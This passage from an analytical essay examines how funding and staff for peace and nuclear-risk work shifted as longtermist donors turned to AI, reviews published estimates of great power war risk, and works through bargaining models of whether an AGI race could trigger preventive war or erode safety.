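The MacArthur Foundation has since returned to the field. Its president, John Palfrey, announced a new Peace Program that will give organisations long-term, flexible funding, the kind that Toma had said the field would miss. On 22 July 2026 the foundation advertised for the programme's first director, a five-year post that may be extended. Neither the announcement nor the advertisement gives a budget. Palfrey's reasons for the programme include growing militarism, competition between major powers, weak international institutions and climate change. He mentions AI once, in a sentence that also covers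 limits on free speech, so AI does not appear to be the reason for the programme.

### Carnegie and the consortium

Carnegie Corporation of New York, since renamed the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, became the largest private funder of nuclear security after MacArthur left. In April 2025 it set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members promised up to $10.2 million over two years. Carnegie's share is up to $4 million, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). The consortium was an open attempt to bring longtermist money into nuclear work. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, hoped to attract donors concerned about existential threats or emerging technologies as well as traditional peace funders.

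The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications for its first round of grants. Its members gave 12 projects a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) had reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000 each, but only three were that large. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for "promising proposals" at more than $68 million, of which the consortium funded about 8 percent.

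AI was a fairly small part of the winning projects. The University of Pennsylvania received $385,000 to study US–China competition and the risks of emerging technologies, and Search for Common Ground received $450,000 for a simulation that uses AI to model how crises escalate. Three projects on nuclear weapons in outer space received about $1.36 million, a quarter of the total.

Of the consortium's two longtermist members, Longview helped pay for ten of the twelve projects, while Founders Pledge, which calls itself a co-founder, helped pay for one, contributing the $40,000 for Inter Mediate. Longview's fund takes a particular interest in how AI affects nuclear deterrence, but it also supports research on arms control, which has become more urgent since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

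In January 2026, Carnegie announced 20 grants worth $8.2 million, eight of them through the consortium (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2026). Only one, $400,000 to train people in both nuclear policy and AI, has AI as a main subject, and it accounts for 5 percent of the money. Adding the simulation by Search for Common Ground raises the share to 10 percent, compared with 59 percent at Founders Pledge. Carnegie also gave $350,000 for unofficial talks between Americans and Russians.

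Older foundations sometimes gave more than longtermists to the same organisations. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Pacific Forum International* lists four grants worth $1.95 million between 2018 and 2022, and Carnegie gave Pacific Forum another $500,000 in 2024. The two grants with published amounts that Founders Pledge made or advised on total $450,000. Founders Pledge says it enabled Pacific Forum to restart the only unofficial US–China dialogue devoted to strategic nuclear issues. That may be right, but Carnegie probably did more to keep the organisation itself going.

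AI may get more attention in future. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), the consortium asked for work on how nuclear risks interact with space, AI and cyber operations, as well as on familiar subjects such as crisis communication and verification. But Carnegie's interest in peace still extends beyond new technology. The Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026), published in October, is about peacebuilding, mediation and accountability.

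### Where the people went

The careers of the best-known advocates fit displacement better than the grants do. After his 2018 talk, Brian Tse went on to Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China. Stephen Clare moved into AI governance. Both may still care about war, since someone worried about great power rivalry could see AI safety work in China as the same project. But the field lost two of the few people who had studied great power war as a cause.

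The Founders Pledge fund lost its specialist in great power conflict, Christian Ruhl, to biosecurity rather than AI. He had managed the fund and done much of its research on hotlines and on how to limit a nuclear war. His staff page at Coefficient Giving says he joined in June 2025 to work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. He seems to have kept some responsibility for the fund, since Founders Pledge calls him its co-lead for 2025 and part of 2026.

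Founders Pledge introduced Libbie Prescott as its new lead for global catastrophic risks in January 2026. The programme's later staff list instead names Matt Lerner, a quantitative social scientist who has run the organisation's whole research team since 2021. The programme's main researcher, Sammy Martin, has a degree in AI and previously worked on AI conflict scenarios. Ruhl had studied international relations and worked at a think tank on global affairs. This change probably affected which kinds of projects the programme found and understood, though it could equally have resulted from a decision to do more on AI.

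Some people moved in the opposite direction, from AI to nuclear policy. Matthew Gentzel had been a policy researcher at OpenAI and a research director at the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and now makes grants on nuclear weapons at Longview. His colleague Carl Robichaud led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie for more than a decade before he took over Longview's nuclear programme. A handful of careers can't establish a trend, especially when they belong to people who happened to write reports or run funds.

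### Did AI take the money?

AI is very unlikely to have caused the general shortage of money for peace work. If all the money from the seven AI grants in 2025 had gone to nuclear weapons work instead, nuclear philanthropy would have gained about $1 million that year. The field had lost about $15 million a year when MacArthur left for its own reasons.

Government cuts are another likely cause. Persbo and Seyle describe how many arms control organisations turned to government funding after the foundations left, and how that money then shrank too. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled much of the US Institute of Peace, which further set back peace research and mediation. Someone looking only at the organisations that ran short of money might easily blame AI, because the cuts coincided with the AI boom.

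A narrower version of the charge is that AI drew longtermist funding away from peace work. Founders Pledge did shift its share of grants toward AI, but its fund had enough money for both. Donors gave it $8.25 million in 2025, and in early December it still had about $7.5 million to spend, more than four times what it had granted that year. Meanwhile, the consortium was choosing among $68 million of promising nuclear proposals. Founders Pledge could have funded several more of them without cancelling any AI grants.

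This has innocent explanations. Much of the money arrived late in the year, Founders Pledge planned to spend most of it over the following quarters, and a small team needs time to investigate grants. But if the fund was short of staff time, AI work could still displace peace work by taking up that time. Founders Pledge often designs a project with the people who will run it, as it did with the Conclave, which takes far more work than choosing among applications. Its staff couldn't use the months they spent on tests of AI manipulation to set up another dialogue between Washington and Beijing. Grant totals can't show how large this effect was.

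AI may also have brought in money that peace work would never have received. Giving to Founders Pledge's whole programme on catastrophic risks grew by 277 percent in 2025, according to its *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. One donor, Jean-Baptiste Rudelle, said he gave because of both advanced AI and rising geopolitical tension. If many others gave for the same reasons, worries about AI helped pay for the nuclear grants too. But one donor's statement is weak evidence, and poor relations between great powers in 2025 could have raised donations even without concern about AI.

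Longview was already planning to put $10 million a year into nuclear security by mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Concern about existential risk in general motivated the funding, which arrived just as the MacArthur Foundation was leaving the field. Longtermism therefore probably brought more money to nuclear work than its later interest in AI took away.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder close to effective altruism, had little funding for work on great power war to withdraw. Its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2018)* lists the organisation's focus areas from before it became Coefficient Giving. Under global catastrophic risks, the list includes biosecurity, forecasting, advanced AI and building up the field, but neither nuclear weapons nor great power war. At most, AI may have kept Open Philanthropy from starting a programme on great power war.

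## Estimates of the risk of war and what they imply for priorities

Whether longtermists were right to put more money and people into AI depends partly on how likely a great power war is, how bad it could get and how much anyone can do about it. Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours estimates all three. Some of his numbers come from data and others are guesses, and they are hard to tell apart in the summary.

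### From two wars a century to 45 percent

Over the past 500 years, great powers have fought about two major wars a century, which implies a 2 percent chance of one starting in any given year. If that rate still holds, the chance of avoiding such a war for 80 years is 0.98^80, or about 20 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 80 percent. 80,000 Hours starts from this calculation, which gives every year the same odds, however good or bad relations between the powers are.

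The count is debatable. The seven studies Levy compared averaged 1.5 wars a century, which would lower the 80 percent estimate to 70 percent. A bigger problem is that the figure of two a century counts only Levy's "general wars", the very large ones. Including smaller wars would raise it, so 2 percent is too low as a historical rate for wars that meet Clare's own threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

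There has been no general war since 1945, and some researchers think this is more than luck. Nuclear weapons have made war between their owners close to suicidal. Democracies almost never fight each other, and their share of the world's countries has risen from under 10 percent in 1945 to about half. Global exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so war now disrupts far more trade, and the United Nations gives rivals somewhere to talk. But democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union stayed at peace, and it gives little reason to expect peace with China or Russia today. Deterrence is a better explanation for peace between these rivals, but a single failure could lead to war.

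The reply is that 80 years is too short to tell whether the risk of war has fallen. Even if it hadn't, the world had a one in five chance of a peace this long, which is not unusual. The Cold War superpowers also came close to war. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and American fighters with nuclear weapons took off to protect it, but the pilot noticed his mistake and turned back before they met. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* that the long peace is statistically consistent with an unchanged risk of war. Clare finds it hard to give that view less than about a 15 percent chance of being right.

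He combined the two views in a calculation that anyone can repeat. Either the yearly risk has stayed at 2 percent, or it fell by four-fifths after 1945, to 0.4 percent. Leaving aside the length of the peace, he gave constant risk a 65 percent chance of being right, mostly because states still compete without a world government above them. Then he counted the peace as evidence. Seventy-seven years without a major war had a 21 percent chance under constant risk and a 73 percent chance under the lower risk:

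- constant risk: 0.65 × 0.21 = 0.14
- lower risk: 0.35 × 0.73 = 0.26

The lower risk now has a weight of 0.26 out of 0.40, or 65 percent, and constant risk has the other 35 percent. Over the next 77 years, constant risk implies a 79 percent chance of war and the lower risk implies 27 percent. The weighted average, 0.35 × 0.79 + 0.65 × 0.27, is 45 percent.

Only the 2 percent comes from history. Nobody has measured the four-fifths fall in risk, and the starting weights are Clare's opinion. Starting with 80 percent on constant risk gives about a 55 percent chance of war, and starting with 40 percent gives about 35 percent.

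If the annual probability of war is constant, a 45 percent chance by 2100 implies a 19 percent chance by 2050, not the 22 percent Clare gives. The constant rate would be just under 0.8 percent a year, which adds up to 45 percent over 77 years and 19 percent over 27. The 22 percent probably comes from running the two hypotheses separately up to 2050, which gives 21 or 22 percent depending on whether 2050 itself counts. That method puts more of the risk in the early years, because each further year of peace makes the lower rate more believable. The mistake is small, and Clare's own forecast for 2050 doesn't depend on it.

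### Why the published probabilities differ

Clare and Founders Pledge have published several probabilities that seem to contradict each other, mostly because they use different definitions and cover different periods. The last column spreads each probability evenly over its period.

| Estimate | What counts | Probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare's main forecast | At least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with a great power on each side | 30 percent before 2050 | 1.3 percent |
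| Clare's weighted model | A major great power war | 45 percent by 2100 | 0.8 percent |
| Clare's world war forecast | A war one could reasonably call World War III | 10 percent before 2050 | 0.4 percent |
| Founders Pledge | A war on the scale of the Second World War or larger | One in three over 100 years | 0.4 percent |

Clare rounds his 30 percent to "one in three" in the profile's summary. That figure is high because a border war that killed a thousand soldiers would count. Founders Pledge also estimates a one-in-three chance, but of a far larger war over a far longer period. It weighted three models by how convincing it found them: the historical rate, a statistical model of war sizes, and a model in which the risk fell after 1945. Its estimate implies a risk of about 10 percent by 2050, almost exactly Clare's forecast for a world war.

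The 45 percent is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. Clare describes it as the chance of a "World War III-like conflict", but his model then gives 22 percent by 2050, twice his own forecast for a world war. He also says that a third world war is much less likely than his 30 percent, so the forecast is probably closer to what he believes. An older estimate of his is too low to match. He put the chance of a war as bad as the Second World War or worse at about 10 percent over the whole century, as Vasco Grilo quotes in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, a post on the EA Forum. That implies roughly a third of the yearly rate at Founders Pledge, for what sounds like the same kind of war. Definitions can't explain this difference, so either Clare changed his mind or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

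Forecasting questions have the same problem. In March 2023, the median date on the forecasting website Metaculus for the next great power war was 2048. That implies a much higher risk than Clare's 30 percent by 2050, but the Metaculus question counted a conflict between any two of the ten biggest military spenders, even if it involved only the occupation of territory and 250 casualties.

### What forecasters have said since 2023

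Metaculus pools many people's forecasts and gives more weight to forecasters with good track records. 80,000 Hours took most of its outside estimates from the site in 2023, and some of them have since fallen considerably.

In June 2023, forecasters put the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 17 percent. By December 2024, the forecast was 9 percent on Metaculus' *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?*, which had 433 participants. In November 2025, it was about 5 percent on a conditional version of the question, will_aldred's *US-China war before 2035?* (2024). The shorter time left before 2035 explains only a little of this decline. If the yearly risk had stayed the same, the forecast would have fallen from 17 percent to about 14 percent by November 2025.

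The 5 percent estimate is less reliable than the 9 percent one because it came from only 22 people. They also gave almost the same answer whether or not the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, so probably few of them thought hard about the condition. Still, related forecasts from the same month, listed beside TomL's *US-China war before 2035* (2021), were also fairly low, at 2.5 percent for active warfare before 2027 and 15 percent for a war before 2050.

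The forecast on AlyssaStevens' *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (2021) also fell, from 20 percent in June 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. The 2023 forecast for a war between China and India before 2035 was 19 percent. That was the highest probability per year of the three wars, though a war between China and India has the least to do with AI competition.

If the three risks were independent, the 2023 forecasts would imply a 46 percent chance of at least one war, well above Clare's 30 percent. Using the newer figures for the two American rivalries, including 15 percent for a war with China before 2050, lowers this to 38 percent. The true total should be lower, since the same conditions could lead to more than one of these wars.

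The only forecast that has gone up is the most dramatic one, Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which rose from 20 percent in March 2023 to 22 percent in September 2026. Because less time is left, the implied yearly risk rose by more than a quarter. To count, a war must kill over 10 million people and involve countries with more than 30 percent of the world's economy or half its population. The 22 percent is hard to reconcile with the forecasts for wars of any size, which are 15 percent for the United States and China and 10 percent for the United States and Russia, because most such wars would kill far fewer than 10 million people. The forecasts are up to eleven months apart and come from different groups of forecasters, but the narrower questions are probably the better guide.

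Experts and practised forecasters disagree most about nuclear war. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. If the superforecasters are even roughly right, nearly all the wars in that 22 percent would have to kill 10 million people mainly by means other than nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops that brought experts and forecasters together to discuss hypothetical crises, partly to find out why they disagree.

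Surveys of foreign policy experts seem far gloomier. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 experts by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in late 2025. More than 40 percent expected a world war within ten years, and 70 percent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50 percent two years earlier. But these figures are the shares of experts who expected each event, not the probabilities they gave it. If every expert put the chance of a world war at 45 percent, none would "expect" one, and the survey would show zero.

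Such answers can also change sharply from one year to the next. In late 2025, 22 percent of respondents expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within a decade, down from 48 percent in the survey a year earlier. The danger itself is unlikely to have halved in that time.

For Stares' *Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (2025), the Council on Foreign Relations asked American experts to rank conflicts for the coming year alone. They rated both a severe crisis over Taiwan and armed clashes between Russia and NATO as moderately likely, according to the list reprinted in The News' *Conflicts to watch in 2026*. The ranking is useful for deciding which conflicts to watch, but "moderately likely" can't be converted into a probability for 2050.

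### Whether AI has moved the forecasts

If rapid progress in AI makes war more likely, forecasters have had several years to include that in their estimates. On the World War III question, Metaculus lists "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) among the factors that raise the probability. It also lists rising military spending, so even the two-point increase can't all be attributed to AI.

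One Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, directly addresses the link between AGI and war. In October 2024, the median forecast from 36 people was 10 percent. Over five years, that is about 2 percent a year, roughly twice the rate implied by the 22 percent before 2050. However, "will there have been" could also cover a war that started before AGI. If AGI were nine years away, the 10 percent would cover fourteen years, and the yearly risk would be no higher than the 22 percent implies.

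Fifty-eight percent of the Atlantic Council's experts expect AGI by 2036, but 56 percent think AI will on balance be good for global affairs. The share expecting a world war has barely changed from the 40 percent in the Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025).

There is little sign that AI has raised forecasters' estimates of the risk of great power war. The estimate for war between the United States and China, where an effect should be easiest to see, fell by about half or more while AI was advancing very quickly. AI could still have raised the risk while something else lowered it by more, and the forecasters could be wrong. But anyone who claims that AI has made great power war more likely has to rely on theory, because the forecasts don't support the claim.

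### How large a war could get

Clare uses a dataset of 95 wars between states since 1816. The median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the mean is 334,000. The Second World War, with almost 17 million battle deaths, accounts for more than half of the total. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that most wars are small but a few are large enough to dominate the average. We can therefore infer very little about the next big war from a long run of small ones.

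The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson found that wars become about a third as likely with each tenfold increase in size. This pattern is called a power law, and Braumoeller fitted one to the data. He estimated that a war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as bad as the Second World War, and at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone.

The second figure can be roughly derived from Richardson's rule. Eight billion battle deaths is about 240 times as many as twice the Second World War's toll. That is slightly more than two tenfold increases in size, which makes such a war about thirteen times less likely and turns 1 in 200 into about 1 in 2,700. The estimate therefore extrapolates across a range of sizes in which no war has ever happened.

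Wars start about once every two years. At that rate, the model gives an extinction risk of about 0.5 percent over 30 years (fifteen wars) and 1.5 percent over a century (fifty wars). Clare gives two reasons why this might be too low. Much of the data comes from wars fought with cannons and horses, and Braumoeller counted only soldiers' deaths. If one civilian died for every soldier, about four billion battle deaths would be enough to cause extinction. But killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop first. The model also gives a war between two small neighbours the same chance of growing as one between two nuclear powers. Overall, Clare thinks 1.5 percent is too high.

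Grilo thinks Clare's older estimate of the risk of extinction from war is too high by a factor of about a billion. He took yearly battle deaths as a share of the world's population, kept the worst tenth of years and fitted more than a hundred types of curve to them. A power law gave a 0.012 percent chance of extinction per year, almost exactly Clare's figure. The median of the hundred best-fitting curves was about 6 in 100 trillion. Another type of curve, the one supported by statistical theory for extreme events, gave zero.

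This result is too uncertain to count as a refutation. About a hundred of the curves fitted the data almost perfectly but gave yearly extinction risks from zero to 15.7 percent, so the data can't show which curve is right. Aaron Clauset, who has published on the statistics of war, told Grilo that a close fit of this kind is a poor test for heavy-tailed data. He said of the whole exercise that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Grilo accepted that his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He also said that weapons technology might justify a much higher figure, though he would want extraordinary evidence for it.

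### How Clare reaches 0.05 to 2 percent

Clare lowered Braumoeller's 1.5 percent to 1 percent for the top of his range. He has reasons for going lower, but no calculation that gives 1 percent.

Clare reached his lower estimate by adding up the risks from different types of weapons. 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons over the next century at about 0.01 percent, and Clare guesses that half of that, or 0.005 percent, comes from a major conflict. He then assumes the same figure for each of biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional war, which brings the total to 0.025 percent, or 1 in 4,000.

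The range for extinction is therefore 0.025 to 1 percent. To allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently change civilisation for the worse, Clare doubles both ends, which gives 0.05 to 2 percent. A war that kills 800 million people is perhaps three times as likely as one that kills eight billion, but its long-term effects are much less clear, so he treats the two dangers as about equal.

Almost every step is a judgement, and Clare acknowledges that his estimates have serious weaknesses. The top of his range is 40 times the bottom. The top is also close to the 1.7 percentage points implied by Ord's guess, but that agreement means little because Ord included the effects of cold rivalry and Clare did not.

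### Easing tension or working on one risk

An 80,000 Hours reader also needs to know how much one more person could achieve, which depends partly on how many people already work on the problem. Clare's estimate of 13,000 starts from 250,000 US government employees whose work broadly relates to great power war. He assumes that 5 percent of their effort goes to the issues that matter most here, which gives 12,500 people. Applying the same 5 percent to 10,000 researchers in think tanks and universities adds 500. He thinks including the rest of the world could double or triple the total. The 5 percent is also a guess, and at 1 percent the total would be 2,600.

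Clare's argument for working on war is that easing tension between great powers would reduce five risks at once: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. But he guesses that conflict is at least ten times harder to reduce than a specific risk, which would make direct work on one risk about twice as effective. He concludes that most people should choose a specific risk unless they would be at least two or three times more effective working on war. He warns that this estimate is very rough and could easily be wrong.

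The calculation assumes that the five risks are equally large and that great power tension causes all of each risk. Changing either assumption changes the answer a lot. In the table below, total existential risk is 100 points. The same amount of work removes either 10 percent of one specific risk or 1 percent of great power tension, which keeps Clare's tenfold difference. The shares of risk are invented for illustration.

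| Assumption | Points removed by easing tension | By direct work on AI | By direct work on biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal risks, tension causes all of each | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Five equal risks, tension causes half of each | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI is 80 points and the others 5 each, tension causes all of each | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| AI is 80 points, tension causes half of each risk | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
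| AI is 80 points, tension causes none of the AI risk and all of the rest | 0.2 | 8 | 0.5 |

Clare guesses that a major conflict accounts for only half of the nuclear risk, which suggests that his two-to-one ratio in favor of direct work overstates the case for working on war. If the same were true of every risk, the ratio would be four to one.

When AI makes up most of the risk, direct work on AI beats the alternatives by at least eight to one. But if tension causes all of that AI risk, easing tension does twice as much good as working on biological risk, and four-fifths of the benefit comes through AI. This is the strongest case for the merger. Someone who believes that AI makes up most of the risk and that tension causes it should value peace between great powers mainly for its effect on AI risk, and should still rank it above most other causes. If tension has no effect on AI risk, easing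 it does only a fifth as much good, which is less than biological work does.

Crowding could overturn even direct AI work's eight-to-one advantage. Clare's comparison relies on an old count of 400 people working on AI risk. If the field has grown tenfold since then and each extra person's contribution has shrunk in proportion, as the neglectedness formula implies, direct AI work would remove 0.8 points instead of 8. That is slightly less than easing tension would remove if tension causes all the risk. Contributions may not shrink that fast, and Clare's tenfold guess may already allow for some crowding. Nobody seems to have redone the comparison since 2023.

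Efforts to reduce the risk of war can also make things worse. Clare gives the example of nuclear deterrence. If nuclear weapons made a great power war ten times as deadly but a tenth as likely, the expected number of deaths would stay the same, and he can't say which effect is larger in reality. If three in ten efforts to ease tension backfired, each doing as much harm as a successful one does good, the net benefit would fall by 60 percent.

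Talks between the United States and China about AI might avoid some of the tenfold handicap, because they deal with one dispute instead of the whole relationship. Suppose they were only twice as hard as direct work on AI, and tension caused half of an 80-point AI risk. The same effort would then remove 2 points, which is four times as much as general peace work under that assumption, but only a quarter as much as direct work before any allowance for crowding. A funder who accepted those numbers would pay for the AI dialogue and turn down the one on Taiwan, but the twofold difficulty and the one-half share are both invented.

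## Theories of how AI competition and war raise each other's risk

Longtermists often claim both that AI makes great power war more likely and that tension between states makes AI more dangerous. Both claims rest on theory, but they come from different models, and either could be true if the other is false.

### Why rational states fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should do better by agreeing on the likely result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 20 points by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 points to each. Any split that gives both more than 30 is better for both than war, so they could settle on 50–50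 or even 65–35.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes from Fearon two reasons why states may fight instead of reaching a deal. The first is private information. States exaggerate their strength to get better terms, so a rival may act on the mistaken belief that a state is bluffing. The second is the commitment problem, in which a deal acceptable today fails because the side gaining power can't bind itself to keep it. The essay treats the commitment problem as the greater danger in the run-up to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over sources of future power to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the balance of power.

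### A preventive war over AI, with numbers

Suppose the United States is close to building AI that would give it decisive military power, and China has to decide whether to attack first. Oscar Delaney casts the two countries in the same roles in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, and notes that the logic also works the other way round. Of the 100 points in dispute, 10 belong to the period before the shift and 90 to the much longer period after it. A war today would be an even contest that costs each side 20 points. After the shift, China would win only 10 percent of the time, and any later bargain would reflect that and give it a tenth of the 90 points. China's choices are worth:

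- attacking now: 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30
- waiting: at most 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19

China does better by attacking than by waiting, even on the generous assumption that the United States concedes everything until the shift happens. Yet war is worse for both countries than an equal split, which would give each 50 points instead of 30. The United States could promise that split, but China could not enforce the promise once the United States had decisive AI.

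The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Attack | Wait | Better for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 19 | Attack |
| Smaller shift: China would still win 30 percent of later wars | 30 | 37 | Wait |
| Slower shift: half of the 100 points come before it | 30 | 55 | Wait |
| Costlier war: 40 points instead of 20 | 10 | 19 | Wait |
| Unclear lead: China sees only a 50 percent chance of a shift | 30 | 37 | Wait |

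Other things equal, waiting becomes better for China if its chance of winning a later war is above about 22 percent, if a war would do it more than 31 points of damage, or if it is less than about 69 percent sure that the shift is coming. A preventive war over AI makes sense only if the attacker expects a large, fast shift and can stop it without suffering more damage than it can bear.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close it really is. A government that was wrongly 80 percent sure of a shift in power would attack needlessly. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI, such as hacking, cost so little that a state has little reason to hold back,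 even if the attack will probably fail.

The example also leaves out the option of catching up. Mueller thinks China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy what they learn and try to make better use of it. Bombing the companies' data centres would interfere with that plan.

### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

In a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, written thirty years after his original paper, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to cause a shift this large between nuclear powers. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AGI made a country vastly richer, that country would be little more able to conquer a nuclear rival.

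AGI could change this only by making possible either a disarming first strike or an almost perfect defence. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, choose its moves at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

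If Fearon is right, China would keep far more than a tenth of its bargaining power after the shift, and it would lose far more than 31 points by attacking the United States. Either would be enough to make waiting better than attacking. But his argument is strongest for invasions of nuclear states, and a war between the United States and China would more likely start over Taiwan. Fearon accepts that AGI could sometimes help an attacker seize territory, for instance if China used better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on the island. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The more both sides care about Taiwan, the more risk they may accept.

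A modest improvement in first-strike ability could also be dangerous, because the threatened state would build more weapons or change how it deploys them. Fearon concedes that such an arms race has its own risks. The United States, China and Russia are already modernising their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence, according to Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

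According to *Bargaining*, a set of course notes, he suggested in his 1995 paper that a first-strike advantage usually narrows the range of possible deals without eliminating it. In the simple example at the start, any split between 30–70 and 70–30 was better than war. If striking first raised a state's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, each side would demand at least 40 points, leaving only splits between 40–60 and 60–40.

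AI could also speed up fighting, leaving less time to negotiate one of those deals. 80,000 Hours worries that governments will feel pressure to use AI in nuclear command systems to process data and decide faster, even though AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, however, that AI itself won't start a nuclear war any time soon.

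Some effects might favour peace. Sarah Kreps argues that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. Fearon points out that generals who suspect their systems have been hacked will be less confident in any complicated attack. Theory alone can't settle which effects are larger, though war games offer some evidence about behaviour in a crisis.

### Why RAND's analysts think preventive war is unlikely

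RAND has published several analyses of whether AGI would lead states to preventive war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability low in absolute terms. They also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

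The bargaining example suggests why. Suppose the United States already has decisive AI and a 90 percent chance of winning a war today, but expects only a 50 percent chance once China catches up. Attacking is worth 70 points to it (0.9 × 100 − 20), and waiting is worth at most 55 (10 + 0.5 × 90). This 15-point advantage for attacking is larger than China's 11 points in the original example, and the stronger country would probably also suffer less in the war. Longtermists who worry that a frightened China would attack an American AI project may therefore be focusing on the less likely attacker.

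Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives other reasons to expect peace. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and new weapons would still have to be manufactured. Neither country would then face a single moment when it had to strike or submit. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual, and care about putting AI to use as well as building the best model.

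This argument depends on the speed of the shift, and the example supports it, since a slow shift made waiting much more attractive. It is also the part of the case that new evidence could most easily weaken. Mueller didn't expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that armies and economies would need several more years to absorb it. If AI automated its own development and capabilities jumped within months, that reason for confidence would disappear. Fearon's reason would remain, because his argument about nuclear weapons doesn't depend on how soon AGI or superintelligence arrives.

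Longtermist donors helped pay for some of this research. Founders Pledge, Longview, Open Philanthropy and others made or recommended gifts that partly fund the RAND programme behind the collection by Kreps and colleagues. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Several of the analysts in the collection think that fears of an AI war are exaggerated, a view that gives little support to the donors' concerns.

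### How rivalry makes AI more dangerous

The other half of the theory is about how rivalry affects AI development when there is no war. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, everyone is left with nothing.

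A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

In one example, two countries know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, accepting defeat is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the follower. Cutting its own safety to just under 0.3 would let the follower win, which is worth almost 0.3, so the leader has to take more risk to stay ahead. At a safety level of 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 from accepting defeat and slightly less from overtaking, so it gives up. The leader stops there, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

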